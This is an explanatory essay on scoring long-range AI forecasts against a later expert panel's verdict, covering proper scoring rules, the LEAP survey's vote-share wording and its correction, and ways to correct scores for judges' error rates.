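# Resolving long-range AI forecasts by the verdict of a later expert panel

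## Why some forecasts cannot be scored without a later judge

A forecast can be scored only after someone decides how its question came out, a decision forecasters call the resolution. Usually the tournament organiser can take the answer from a published statistic or an election result. Forecasts that reach decades ahead often cannot be resolved this way because they concern things no agency measures, such as how far AI has progressed or how much it has changed society. One proposal is to convene a panel of experts after the date has passed, ask them what happened, and score the forecasts against their answer.

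Interest in the idea has grown as AI forecasters have become more skilled. These systems can state a probability for 2045 as easily as for next month. Nobody appears to have run the whole procedure on an AI system's forecasts yet. Most of the evidence on how it would work comes from human forecasts that people graded later, and from expert panels that have not yet given their verdicts.

### From question to score

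The question "Will US unemployment exceed 5% in December 2027, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics?" has a resolution date and names a source of ground truth, meaning a recorded fact or measurement that settles the question without anyone's overall judgment. Suppose a forecaster answers 20%. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with "yes" coded as 1 and "no" as 0. The forecaster scores (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 if unemployment stays at or below 5%, and (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if it exceeds 5%. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever the outcome.

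The squaring matters. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance. Reporting 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while claiming certainty gives 0.30. In general, a forecaster who believes p and reports q expects

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster cannot change the second term, and the first is zero when q = p, so an honest forecast gets the best expected score. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. The absolute difference between probability and outcome is not proper, because a forecaster who believes 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% but only 0.30 for claiming certainty.

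### What the tests of AI forecasters measure

Scoring works well when many questions resolve quickly, and tests of AI forecasters rely on such questions. The best-known test, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who were exceptionally accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. Some of its questions come from templates applied to regularly updated data series, such as share prices and economic statistics. Others come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and concern one-off events.

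On ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, superforecasters still led the best AI systems by 0.017 Brier points in model runs from October 2025. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* extrapolated that the gap would close around November 2026. It seems to have closed somewhat sooner. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecaster median on market questions. The confidence intervals overlap a good deal, so the result is better evidence of parity than of an AI lead.

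There are reasons to discount even the claim of parity a little. *Not So Fast*, from Good Judgment, the company that certifies many superforecasters, objects that the human baseline dates from a single exercise in 2024. The institute concedes that its statistical link to that baseline grows less reliable with time, and it planned a new human round for fall 2026. On market questions, forecasters also receive the current market price. Dominus (2026) examined this in *The Copier Line* and found that, after correcting for the number of tests, none of the 527 forecasters the benchmark had tested as of 11 August 2026 beat that price. In a separate comparison on the platform Metaculus, which Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* discusses, off-the-shelf models were close to the crowd's forecast in May 2026 but well behind the professionals.

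The dispute over parity matters little for forecasts about 2045. A system reaches ForecastBench's main leaderboard 50 days after submission, and a preliminary one after about ten. The wait is short because developers want a score while the system is still in use, and because the benchmark needs questions that a database or a platform will settle. Skill at these short-range questions is some evidence of skill at long-range ones, but the tests cannot show how much carries over.

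### Late answers and missing answers

A long-range question can be hard to score because its answer comes too late to be useful, or because it has no clear answer even when the date arrives. People often treat these as the same problem, but a later panel helps only with the second.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a recurring survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. One question asks what percentage of US ride-hailing trips self-driving cars will provide in 2030. Forecasts on this question can't be scored until the year is over, but the companies' trip counts should then supply the answer. Another question asks whether AI progress by the end of 2030 will best match a "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" scenario, and someone will have to judge which scenario fits best. In the rapid scenario, no freelance software engineer can outperform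 AI, and robots can fix the plumbing in any home in the world. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots still need occasional human guidance.

Suppose that by 2030 AI can program as well as the rapid scenario describes, but robots are only as capable as in the slow one. Each component could be checked against the record, but someone would still have to decide how much weight to give programming relative to physical work such as plumbing. To allow for mixed outcomes, the survey asks respondents to choose the scenario that fits "in sum", and its plan is to resolve the question by surveying a panel of experts in December 2030. The survey describes another question, whether AI's impact by 2040 will rank with that of electricity or the wheel, as inherently subjective and does not plan to resolve it.

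### The Riemann proof and the Millennium Prize question

Forecasts about mathematics should be possible to score without a later judge. LEAP asked whether AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000, with a prize of $1 million for each. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), experts put the chances at 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by the end of 2030 and 60% by the end of 2040.

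AI has since solved two of them. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had found a singularity in the Navier-Stokes equations of fluid flow (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*). On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with the company's model Claude. The proof is around 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step (Yates, 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). The next day, two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library declared "full confidence" in the proof (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

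The survey question needs more than the proof to resolve to "yes". Murphy and colleagues require credible reports by the Clay Institute that a solution "has been found", either by AI or by people who testify that AI helped them substantially. Help counts as substantial if most of a panel of five mathematicians in the field agree that the AI's contribution was original, important and probably impossible without the AI. Without a credible report from Clay, the question resolves to "no".

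Clay published a statement on the proof, *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), on 4 December 2026. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026) reports the institute's position that a computer check does not satisfy the prize rules, and that mathematicians must also understand the proof and it must gain broad acceptance. Whether that leaves the survey question open depends on how one reads "found". In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and a co-author of the LEAP paper, took the strict view that "solved" means solved under Clay's own rules, which require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance. He therefore gave 2% for 2027 and 40% for 2030. A proof from the autumn of 2026 cannot complete the two-year wait before the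 autumn of 2028, so on this reading the 2027 question looks set to resolve "no". On the literal reading, an acknowledgement from Clay that a solution exists would be enough to send the question to the five mathematicians.

Under the same scoring formula, the choice of resolution determines which forecaster does better. If the 2027 question resolves to "no", Mayland's 2% forecast scores a nearly perfect 0.0004, and a forecaster who said 90% scores 0.81. If it resolves to "yes", Mayland scores 0.96 and the other forecaster 0.01.

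The five mathematicians would also have to use their judgment. Both of the AI-assisted teams in the Navier-Stokes race relied heavily on a strategy by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had come close without AI. Quanta Magazine quotes Martínez-Zoroa as saying that it "would have been nice to do this ourselves", and a panel would have to guess whether they would have succeeded. But that guess would concern only one clause of the question, and that clause is about a theorem that a computer has checked. The question about rapid progress has no comparable checked result behind it, so the panel verdict, the answer that the judges give as a group, has to stand in for the fact.

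### Why old forecasts resist grading

Luke Muehlhauser tried to learn how accurate long-range forecasts are by checking old ones for Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, but he found little beyond a list of obstacles. One obstacle is that many old forecasts are too vague to score. A forecast from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but it didn't specify how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Another was for a central data store with "wide access" by 1991, which came true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands of people or billions.

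Even a precisely worded forecast can be hard to score. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over at about 232 million by 2000. A later study that Muehlhauser commissioned found two sources for the true number, but they disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

A panel could reduce both problems, since judges can settle on a sensible meaning and weigh conflicting records. But it cannot fill other gaps. Most of the old forecasters gave no probabilities, or used words such as "likely" and "possibly", which a later judge cannot turn into a Brier score. (Muehlhauser repeats a story that the official who told President Kennedy the Bay of Pigs plan had a "fair chance" later said he had meant odds of three to one against.) The old exercises also rarely recorded what a naive method, such as extending the trend, would have predicted at the time, so a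 high share of correct forecasts may only mean that the questions were easy. Anyone who wants a panel to grade today's forecasts in 2046 has to record both the probabilities and the naive predictions now.

### The panel procedure

In a footnote, Muehlhauser describes a remedy he calls the "human judge" approach. The forecaster writes down the imprecise forecast with notes on what would and would not satisfy it, names a judge or a panel, and then predicts what the judge or panel will decide. A question on Metaculus worked roughly this way. Forecasters predicted whether two groups working on "low-energy nuclear reactions" would produce "fairly convincing evidence" of excess heat by the end of 2018. Two named people would decide, and three named physicists would vote if they disagreed.

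Stretched over decades, the procedure runs like this:

1. Record the forecast, with its date, its probability, the notes on meaning and a naive baseline.
2. Wait for the resolution date.
3. Choose the judges. Over two years one can name them in advance; over twenty, one can probably only write down a rule for picking them.
4. Collect a verdict on the original question from each judge.
5. Combine the verdicts, for instance by majority.
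6. Score the forecast against the result.

Suppose a system gave 70% to "yes" and six of nine judges vote "yes". The majority verdict sets the outcome to 1, so the system's Brier score is 0.09. If two of those six had voted "no", the outcome would be 0 and the score would be 0.49.

A later panel's verdict provides an outcome to score forecasts against when events do not provide one. Open Philanthropy's review warns that this approach can be prohibitively expensive, and that judges may be unwilling or unable to serve when the time comes. Relying on a panel also changes what the forecaster is predicting, because the answer depends partly on the judges' psychology.

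A later panel does not shorten the wait for results. For his study of expert political judgment, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts up to 25 years ahead. When he published the results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due, and none of the 25-year ones. The experts' forecasts captured roughly 16% of the variation in outcomes at one to two years and 13% at horizons of mostly three to five years, a modest decline. Further results on the long-range forecasts appeared only in 2023, in an update to the Open Philanthropy review notes, even though Tetlock's questions had clear answers and needed no panel. A panel that meets in 2046 to grade the forecasts of 2026 will almost certainly be judging claims about AI systems that nobody has used for years.

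## What is being predicted: the event, the majority verdict or the vote share

Suppose a panel will decide in 2030 whether AI progress has been rapid. Researchers could ask a forecaster today how likely rapid progress is, how likely a majority of the panel is to say that it happened, and what share of the panel will say so. A forecaster with consistent beliefs may have to give a different number for each question. In 2025, the LEAP survey asked for the vote share but reported the answers as the chance of the event.

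### How LEAP resolves its questions

Murphy and colleagues describe three ways of resolving a LEAP question. They prefer ground truth, either from a reputable data source or from research they commission. For example, a question about FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, resolves by the scores that its developer, Epoch AI, reports. But if Epoch AI stops publishing credible scores, the organisers will settle the answer with help from at least three outside experts.

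Where no data exist, the organisers plan to use "dynamic resolution". On the resolution date, they will ask each member of the LEAP panel for a nowcast, a best estimate of the current true value. For instance, if nobody had counted self-driving taxi trips in 2030, the organisers could use a panel's estimate of the percentage instead.

The last method is an intersubjective metric, which rewards answers by comparing them with other people's answers. It needs neither a later fact nor a later nowcast, so in principle it could be used this year to score a forecast about 2100. No question in LEAP's first three survey waves resolves this way, and in 2025 the organisers were still running experiments to choose a metric. They also want such a metric to give panelists a reason to answer honestly when they nowcast or vote.

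The first-wave question about slow, moderate and rapid progress reads "At the end of 2030, what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario as the best match for the general level of AI progress. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost any freelance programming job of up to five days, and robots can load the dishwasher in any American home without help. The LEAP panel, or another panel with a similar mix of experts, will vote in December 2030.

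Murphy and colleagues rightly list this question under ground truth, because it asks how many panelists will choose "rapid", and anyone can count that, just as they can count taxi trips. The votes themselves are still only the panel's verdict about AI.

### What the 23% meant

On average, experts answered 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. In the original report of November 2025, Murphy and colleagues presented these numbers as probabilities, with the average expert giving a 23% chance that the world would most closely mirror the rapid scenario. Probabilities and vote shares for the three scenarios must both add up to 100%, so readers could not detect the mix-up between them from the totals.

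Yarrow Bouchard (2025) criticised the question in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The original complaint was that even the slow scenario assumes a lot of progress, and respondents had no lower option. Someone who expects AI to stagnate would have to pick "slow" as the closest match, without believing in the household robots it describes. Bouchard also objected that the report left out the words "best matching" when it gave the results. Connacher Murphy, the LEAP paper's first author, agreed that the qualifier belonged there and promised to add it.

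Bouchard added the objection about vote shares on 20 November, using an election as an analogy. A prediction that Joe Biden will win 55% of the vote doesn't tell you his chance of winning the election, which might be 70% or 90%.

Another of Bouchard's examples concerned the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull. Suppose a survey asks what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that it has erupted again. Nearly all of them will agree on whether it has. So a forecaster who puts the chance of an eruption at 51% should apparently answer 100%, and one who puts it at 49% should answer 0%, though neither answer is the forecaster's probability of an eruption.

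Murphy at first defended reporting the results as probabilities because the question relied on intersubjective resolution. Murphy conceded that some people find this unintuitive, but said it allowed the institute to reward good answers. David Mathers, a forecaster on the panel who had been citing the result against Bouchard, admitted that he had misdescribed the question. He had thought it was about the chance that a scenario would win a plurality of the panel. Mathers now thought the question was too confusing to be useful.

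### From a belief to an expected verdict

The forum writer titotal took up the criticism and worked through an example, starting with the version that Mathers had in mind. A forecaster believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance. If it happens, the forecaster expects the panel to say "rapid" 90% of the time. If it doesn't, the panel will still say "rapid" 20% of the time. The panel can therefore reach that verdict in two ways:

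- progress is rapid and the panel recognises it: 0.23 × 0.90 = 0.207
- progress is not rapid and the panel says "rapid" anyway: 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.154

The sum is 0.361, so the forecaster should give a 36% chance of a "rapid" verdict while believing in only a 23% chance of rapid progress. Write p for the probability of the event, a for the panel's hit rate and b for its false-alarm rate. The probability q of a "yes" verdict is then

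q = ap + b(1 − p).

The two numbers differ even if the panel doesn't lean towards "rapid". If it errs 10% of the time in either direction, q is still 28%. When the event is unlikely, there are many more opportunities for a false alarm than for a miss, which pushes q above p. When the event is likely, the effect reverses. With titotal's original rates, the crossover is at p = 2/3, and a forecaster who is 95% sure of rapid progress should give only about 87% for the verdict. Under those rates, q always stays between 20% and 90%, because the panel could err even if the forecaster is certain about AI.

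A researcher who knows a and b can work backwards:

p = (q − b) / (a − b).

Without a and b, an answer of 36% reveals little about the event. The forecaster might trust the panel completely and believe there is a 36% chance of rapid progress. Or they might think the panel will choose "rapid" 36% of the time whatever happens, in which case they could hold any view of AI. Both a and b are the forecaster's own beliefs about the panel, which may differ from how the panel behaves in 2030.

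With three scenarios, the most common answer may fall short of a majority, so a question about the verdict has to specify whether a plurality is enough. For example, a panel might split 40% for rapid, 35% for moderate and 25% for slow.

### Why the best vote share depends on the scoring rule

LEAP asked for the share of panelists who would choose "rapid", not for either of these probabilities, and titotal's next example reuses the 90% and 20% as vote shares. On a panel of 57 people, 90% is about 51 and 20% is about 11. (The post gives 49 and 13, which would be 86% and 23%.) The forecaster expects one of these two results and nothing in between, but has to give a single number.

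The best number depends on how the organisers score it. Call the eventual share X and the forecaster's answer x. Under squared error, the expected penalty is

E[(X − x)²] = Var(X) + (E[X] − x)².

The forecaster can change only the last term, which is zero when x equals the mean of X. Here the mean is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. Using whole numbers of people, it is 0.23 × 51 + 0.77 × 11, or about 20 of the 57. This agrees with titotal's answer despite the slip in the head counts.

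Under absolute error, the penalty is the distance between the forecast and the actual share. Raising the forecast by one point adds a point to the penalty if the share turns out lower and subtracts a point if it turns out higher. The best forecast is therefore the median, which has no more than half the probability on either side. In this example the share has a 77% chance of being 20%, so the median is 20%, or 11 people.

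Whether 36% or 20% is the better answer depends on the scoring rule. With errors measured in percentage points, the expected squared error is about 868 for an answer of 36% and 1,127 for an answer of 20%. The expected absolute error is about 25 points for 36% and 16 for 20%.

Murphy and colleagues score single-number estimates by squared error, and note that forecasters then score best by reporting their average belief. They use a different rule for questions that ask for percentiles, which at the 50th percentile penalises misses in proportion to their size. So if the organisers had asked for the median vote share, the same forecaster should have answered 20% instead of 36%.

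This also resolves the volcano puzzle. If the experts are sure to be unanimous and correct, the vote share will be either 0% or 100%. A forecaster who sees a 51% chance of an eruption should then answer 100% under absolute error, as Bouchard does, but 51% under squared error, where the reported share equals the probability. But the LEAP panel is unlikely to be so united. Murphy mentioned that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived in 2025, while Bouchard regarded that scenario as nearly or fully artificial general intelligence (AGI).

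The chance of a "rapid" verdict and the expected share of "rapid" votes are different quantities. Both come to 36% in titotal's two examples only because titotal used the same pair of numbers for both. If a forecaster believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress, and that 90% of panelists will vote "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't, the expected vote share is 36%. But the majority is always right in this case, so the chance of a "rapid" majority is 23%. The table shows how the answers differ for a forecaster who believes in a 23% chance of rapid progress in every case.

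| Share voting "rapid" if it is true / if it is not | Chance of the event | Chance of a "rapid" majority | Best vote share, squared error | Best vote share, absolute error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% / 0% | 23% | 23% | 23% | 0% |
| 90% / 20% | 23% | 23% | 36% | 20% |
| 60% / 45% | 23% | 23% | 48% | 45% |
| 45% / 10% | 23% | 0% | 18% | 10% |

In the last row the judges are so cautious that "rapid" never wins a majority, even when it is true.

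### The correction and the defence

By 2 December 2025, after discussions with titotal, the institute had corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of LEAP panelists to choose the rapid scenario as the closest match. The institute still defended the design of the question. Researchers want to learn who forecasts well, and they can't score an answer about the event itself if people in 2030 disagree about what happened.

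Ezra Karger, the LEAP paper's corresponding author, gave titotal another reason to have panelists predict their peers' answers. He argued that even if a stubborn panelist, Bob, will say "rapid" whatever happens, asking him to predict what his peers will say separates his own view from the group's in a way that researchers can reward for accuracy. But titotal replied that one number can't separate them, since Bob's prediction mixes his view of AI with his view of the panel. Karger also pointed out that the error had little effect on the report's five main findings, and titotal agreed that it concerned just one of 18 questions.

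The need for a score is a good reason to ask about the panel, but it isn't a reason to ask for the vote share instead of the verdict. A question about which scenario will win the most votes is equally easy to score, and a forecaster can answer it without estimating the size of the dissenting minority.

The correction also fixed only the report. Nobody knows how many respondents read the question as Mathers did, how many simply gave the chance of rapid progress, and how many predicted a vote share. Those who predicted a share would have had to average over several possible futures to get the best score. It seems unlikely that many did this, since the median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey of five or six questions, and the scenario descriptions alone run to more than two pages. The organisers had already dropped a different question, about AI in school classrooms, because forecasters read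 it in opposite ways.

### Two later questions about a verdict

Several of the same researchers changed the wording for a survey that began in October 2025. They asked for the probability that each scenario would be the most common choice among a panel of experts at the end of 2030, and told respondents to allow for both uncertainty about AI and disagreement among the experts. This is a clear question about a verdict, and a better one than LEAP's.

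*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) is less clear when it reports the answers. It describes them in one place as judgments of what a panel would decide, and in another as the probability that the world will end up in each scenario. Economists gave the rapid scenario 14.0% on average. If one economist answered 14% and expected a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the formula would put their belief in rapid progress at about 11%. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, it would be 5%. So when a scenario is unlikely, even a small chance of a false alarm can account for much of the answer.

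The distinction matters for the rest of that paper. Karger and colleagues also asked what would happen to economic growth if progress were rapid, to separate disagreement about AI from disagreement about its effects. The two sets of answers can be combined only if "rapid" means the same thing in both. If a panel wrongly judged progress to be rapid, economic growth would presumably match that of a slower scenario.

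In April and May 2026, LEAP asked its panelists about a majority verdict. They gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists will agree that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median of 80% for both experts and superforecasters. Assuming such a majority forms, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

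The institute's heading for this result is that most experts expect AGI before 2100, with a median forecast of 2050. The heading leaves out the panel and the condition attached to the 2050 date. Multiplying the two medians gives roughly a 40% chance (0.8 × 0.5) of a majority by 2050. Under the same condition, experts put a 75% chance on 2065 or earlier, which gives about 60% (0.8 × 0.75), so the year with an even chance falls between 2050 and 2065.

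The post also seems to define AGI in two ways. In the main text, it is a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In a footnote, it is a commercial system that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The footnote requires more skill but sets no limit on cost. A system could therefore meet the main definition years before it met the footnote's. It could also meet the footnote's definition first, if it cost too much to meet the main one. Panelists who agreed on every fact about such a system could still vote differently if they used different definitions.

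When the deadline is as distant as 2100, it also matters how often the panel votes. Suppose AGI never arrives, but each year from 2027 to 2099 there is an independent 1% chance that a majority wrongly declares it. The chance of at least one false declaration is then 1 − 0.99⁷³, or about 52%. Real errors would not be independent, since many of the same people would vote each year, so the true figure would probably be lower. Even so, a small chance of error in each vote may add up to a large one over 73 years.

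### Separate questions for a machine forecaster

Instead of one question about vote shares, titotal proposed asking several:

- What chance do you give to slow, moderate and rapid progress?
- What is the chance that each will be the panel's most common answer?
- If progress really is rapid, what percentage of the panel will say so? (And the same for the other two scenarios.)

Long surveys tire people out, and Murphy gave this as a reason for keeping the LEAP question short. An AI system can answer many questions without tiring, and a researcher can put each one to it in a fresh session so that one answer doesn't influence the next.

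Asking about the event would give the researcher p, the system's belief about AI itself. This is usually what people want to know, but no later vote can score it directly. Asking about the most common answer gives q, which the panel's verdict can score. A good record on q would show that the system predicts panels well, which requires some mixture of knowledge about AI and about experts. Scoring q gives the system no incentive to report p honestly.

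The conditional question would show how much agreement the system expects in each scenario. titotal counts it among the questions that researchers can score, but to choose which of the three conditional answers to score, someone has to decide which scenario came about, which is the point in dispute. If the panel decides, the system should predict the share for "rapid" in cases where "rapid" wins, which is a different quantity. A researcher could instead multiply each conditional share of "rapid" votes by the probability of its scenario, add the results, and compare the total with the actual share. The system would then also have to predict the "rapid" vote in the slow and moderate scenarios. A match would support the combination of answers, though not each one separately.

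None of titotal's proposed questions gives a and b directly, because a vote share is not the chance of a verdict. The simplest remedy is to ask the system how likely the panel is to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid (a) and if it isn't (b). The answers can then be checked for consistency without waiting for 2030. For example, if the system gives 23% for rapid progress, 90% for a, 20% for b and 23% for a "rapid" verdict, its forecasts are inconsistent, because the first three imply a 36% chance of that verdict.

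## Scoring a forecast against a verdict that may be wrong

The simplest way to use a panel is to put its verdict into the Brier score as if it were the truth. The score is still proper, but it now rewards an honest forecast of the verdict. Let r be the probability that the forecaster reports. As before, p is the forecaster's belief about the event, q is the chance of a "yes" verdict, and a and b are the panel's hit rate and false-alarm rate. The expected score has the same form as for an ordinary Brier score, with q in place of the forecaster's belief about the event:

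q(1 − q) + (r − q)².

The best report is therefore q. Reporting p instead worsens the expected score by (p − q)². For titotal's forecaster, who put the chance of rapid progress at 23% and the chance of a "rapid" verdict at 36%, the difference is 0.017.

Forecasters therefore gain nothing from knowledge that the judges lack, and can lose points by using it. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, describes a game in which two players score when they give a picture the same label. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to write "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species.

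### How the worse forecaster can win

Suppose a set of questions concerns events that never happen, and the panel wrongly says "yes" to 20% of them. One forecaster gives 5% every time and another gives 20%. Against the truth, they score 0.05² = 0.0025 and 0.20² = 0.04, so the first is clearly better. Against the verdict, the expected scores are

- 5% forecaster: 0.16 + (0.05 − 0.20)² = 0.1825
- 20% forecaster: 0.16 + (0.20 − 0.20)² = 0.16

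and the second forecaster wins. A third who gave 0% every time would be perfectly accurate and would come last, with 0.20. More questions would not help, since these are long-run averages.

*Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error* (Ferro, 2017) describes this problem for weather forecasts, where the recorded observation may be wrong. Ferro adds that changes in observation quality can hide real changes in skill. If a later panel's false-alarm rate were 10% instead of 20%, the 0% forecaster's score would improve from 0.20 to 0.10 with no change in the forecasts.

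Rankings have also flipped on real data. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) compares two AI weather models with IFS, the physics-based system of the European weather centre. Researchers commonly treat one of two reconstructions of past temperatures, ERA5 or HRES-fc0, as the truth. For 2022, ERA5 contains 622,799 cases of record heat and HRES-fc0 contains 795,818, but only 317,268 cases appear in both. The AI models had better Brier scores for record heat when scored against HRES-fc0, but IFS had the better score for forecasts three days ahead when scored against ERA5. The researchers could settle the disagreement with readings from 5,778 weather stations, which favoured the AI models, but a panel's organisers will usually have no third source.

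### A score that corrects for the panel's errors

If the organisers know a and b, they can undo the distortion on average. The method comes from machine learning, where Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, used it to train classifiers on examples with some wrong labels. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, applied it to forecasts. For the Brier score, the corrected score is

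- after a "yes" verdict: [(1 − b)(1 − r)² − (1 − a)r²] / (a − b)
- after a "no" verdict: [ar² − b(1 − r)²] / (a − b)

Each line takes the score under the verdict and subtracts part of the score the opposite verdict would have given. Ferro's corrected Brier score for weather forecasts rearranges to the same formula.

To see that it works, suppose the event happened. The panel says "yes" with probability a and "no" with probability 1 − a. When we weight the two lines by these probabilities and add them, the r² terms cancel. The (1 − r)² terms have the coefficient

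[a(1 − b) − (1 − a)b] / (a − b) = (a − b) / (a − b) = 1.

The expected corrected score is therefore (1 − r)², the same score the forecaster would have received against the truth. If the event did not happen, the same steps with weights b and 1 − b give r². The forecaster's best report is again their belief p.

With a = 90% and b = 20%, the correction restores the right order in the example:

| Forecast | Score against the truth | Expected score against the verdict | Corrected score after "yes" | Corrected score after "no" | Expected corrected score |
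| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.0025 | 0.1825 | 1.0311 | −0.2546 | 0.0025 |
| 20% | 0.0400 | 0.1600 | 0.7257 | −0.1314 | 0.0400 |

A single corrected score means little, since it can be negative or greater than 1. Only averages over many questions are useful, and how many depends on the panel. The two possible corrected scores for a forecast differ by (1 − 2r)/(a − b), so the variance is

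q(1 − q)(1 − 2r)² / (a − b)².

This is the variance of the uncorrected score divided by (a − b)². (Liu and Chen write that the variance grows in inverse proportion to a − b, but the formula in their theorem has the square.) As a approaches b, the verdict becomes less informative and the variance grows without limit.

In the example, the 5% forecaster's true lead is 0.0375. For that lead to be twice its standard error, the organisers would need about 84 questions with independent verdicts. If the panel's hit rate were 30% instead of 90%, they would need about 4,100. The first LEAP report covered 18 questions, so this kind of correction looks practical only with many more questions. An AI system could easily supply the forecasts, but the judges would still have to give a verdict on every question.

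### Measuring the error rates with control questions

All of this assumes that someone knows a and b. *Replication Markets* (2020), which tried the corrected score on forecasts about scientific claims, describes the remaining challenge as finding a stand-in for the truth whose error rates are known.

The organisers could measure the rates by mixing control questions, whose answers they already know, into the judges' list. Suppose the true answer is "yes" for 40 controls and "no" for another 40. If the panel says "yes" to 36 of the first group and 8 of the second, the estimates are a = 90% and b = 20%. Meteorologists have done something similar for tornado sightings and pilots' reports of icing. *Incorporating misclassification error in skill assessment* uses more reliable data, or expert opinion, to estimate how often such reports are wrong.

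Forty controls of each kind is not many. Suppose the true false-alarm rate is 20% but the organisers happen to count only four false alarms and put b at 10%. In the earlier example, where no event ever happens, the report with the best corrected score is then

(0.20 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 12.5%.

The forecasts of 5% and 20% are equally far from 12.5%, so the better forecaster's lead disappears. There is about an 8% chance of counting four or fewer.

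More controls would reduce this sampling error, but the controls are probably also too easy. I expect that to be the larger problem, and adding more controls wouldn't solve it. The organisers can only use questions with known answers as controls, but they need the panel for questions whose answers are unknown.

A panel that can correctly judge whether self-driving cars passed a given share of trips may do much worse at judging whether AI progress was "rapid". Error rates measured on control questions like the first would then be too low for questions like the second, however many controls the organisers used.

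Controls also need trustworthy answers. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026), which deals with AI judges, notes that if the people who build the reference set share the judges' biases, the estimated error will be wrong and the problem can't be detected from the data. Organisers could reduce this risk by taking controls only from measured facts, but the controls would then be even less like the real questions.

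### Estimating the error rates from the votes alone

Organisers can also estimate error rates without knowing any answers, by looking at how the judges agree and disagree. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed the standard method for medical records. It works in a loop:

1. Guess the true answer to each question, for instance from the majority vote.
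2. Treat the guesses as correct and calculate each judge's hit rate and false-alarm rate.
3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability of "yes" for each question, giving more weight to the more accurate judges.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, with the probabilities in place of the guesses, until the numbers settle.

The method needs at least three judges. Three judges can produce eight patterns of votes, and the frequencies of those patterns give seven independent numbers. That is just enough to estimate each judge's hit rate and false-alarm rate, plus the overall proportion of true "yes" answers.

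Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, applied this kind of model to three specialists who checked chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers for thickening of the lung lining. All three found nothing in 1,513 men and thickening in 34, and they disagreed about the other 145. If the majority was always right, the specialists missed 15%, 25% and 16% of the true cases. The model's estimates were higher, at 24%, 36% and 25%, because it allows for cases that the majority missed. At those rates, the majority would miss about 19% of true cases.

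Even with 1,692 X-rays, the standard errors on the miss rates were 11 to 17 percentage points, because only about 90 men had thickening by the model's estimate. A panel that judges a few dozen forecasts could learn very little this way.

The model also assumes that the judges make their errors independently. Walter and Irwig warn that doctors with similar training tend to misread the same patients. Their agreement then looks like accuracy, and the estimated error rates come out too low. A judge who doesn't share the common mistake may even look the least competent. With four or more judges, researchers can test whether the votes fit the model, but the test may not detect shared errors. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) notes that majority voting is more robust than the Dawid-Skene method when the model's assumptions are wrong.

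Liu and Chen use a simpler version that gives every judge the same average error rates. They calculate how often one randomly chosen judge says "yes", and how often two or three randomly chosen judges all say "yes", then solve for the error rates. They also need to know whether "yes" or "no" is more often the true answer, because otherwise they can't distinguish a panel that is usually right from one that is usually wrong.

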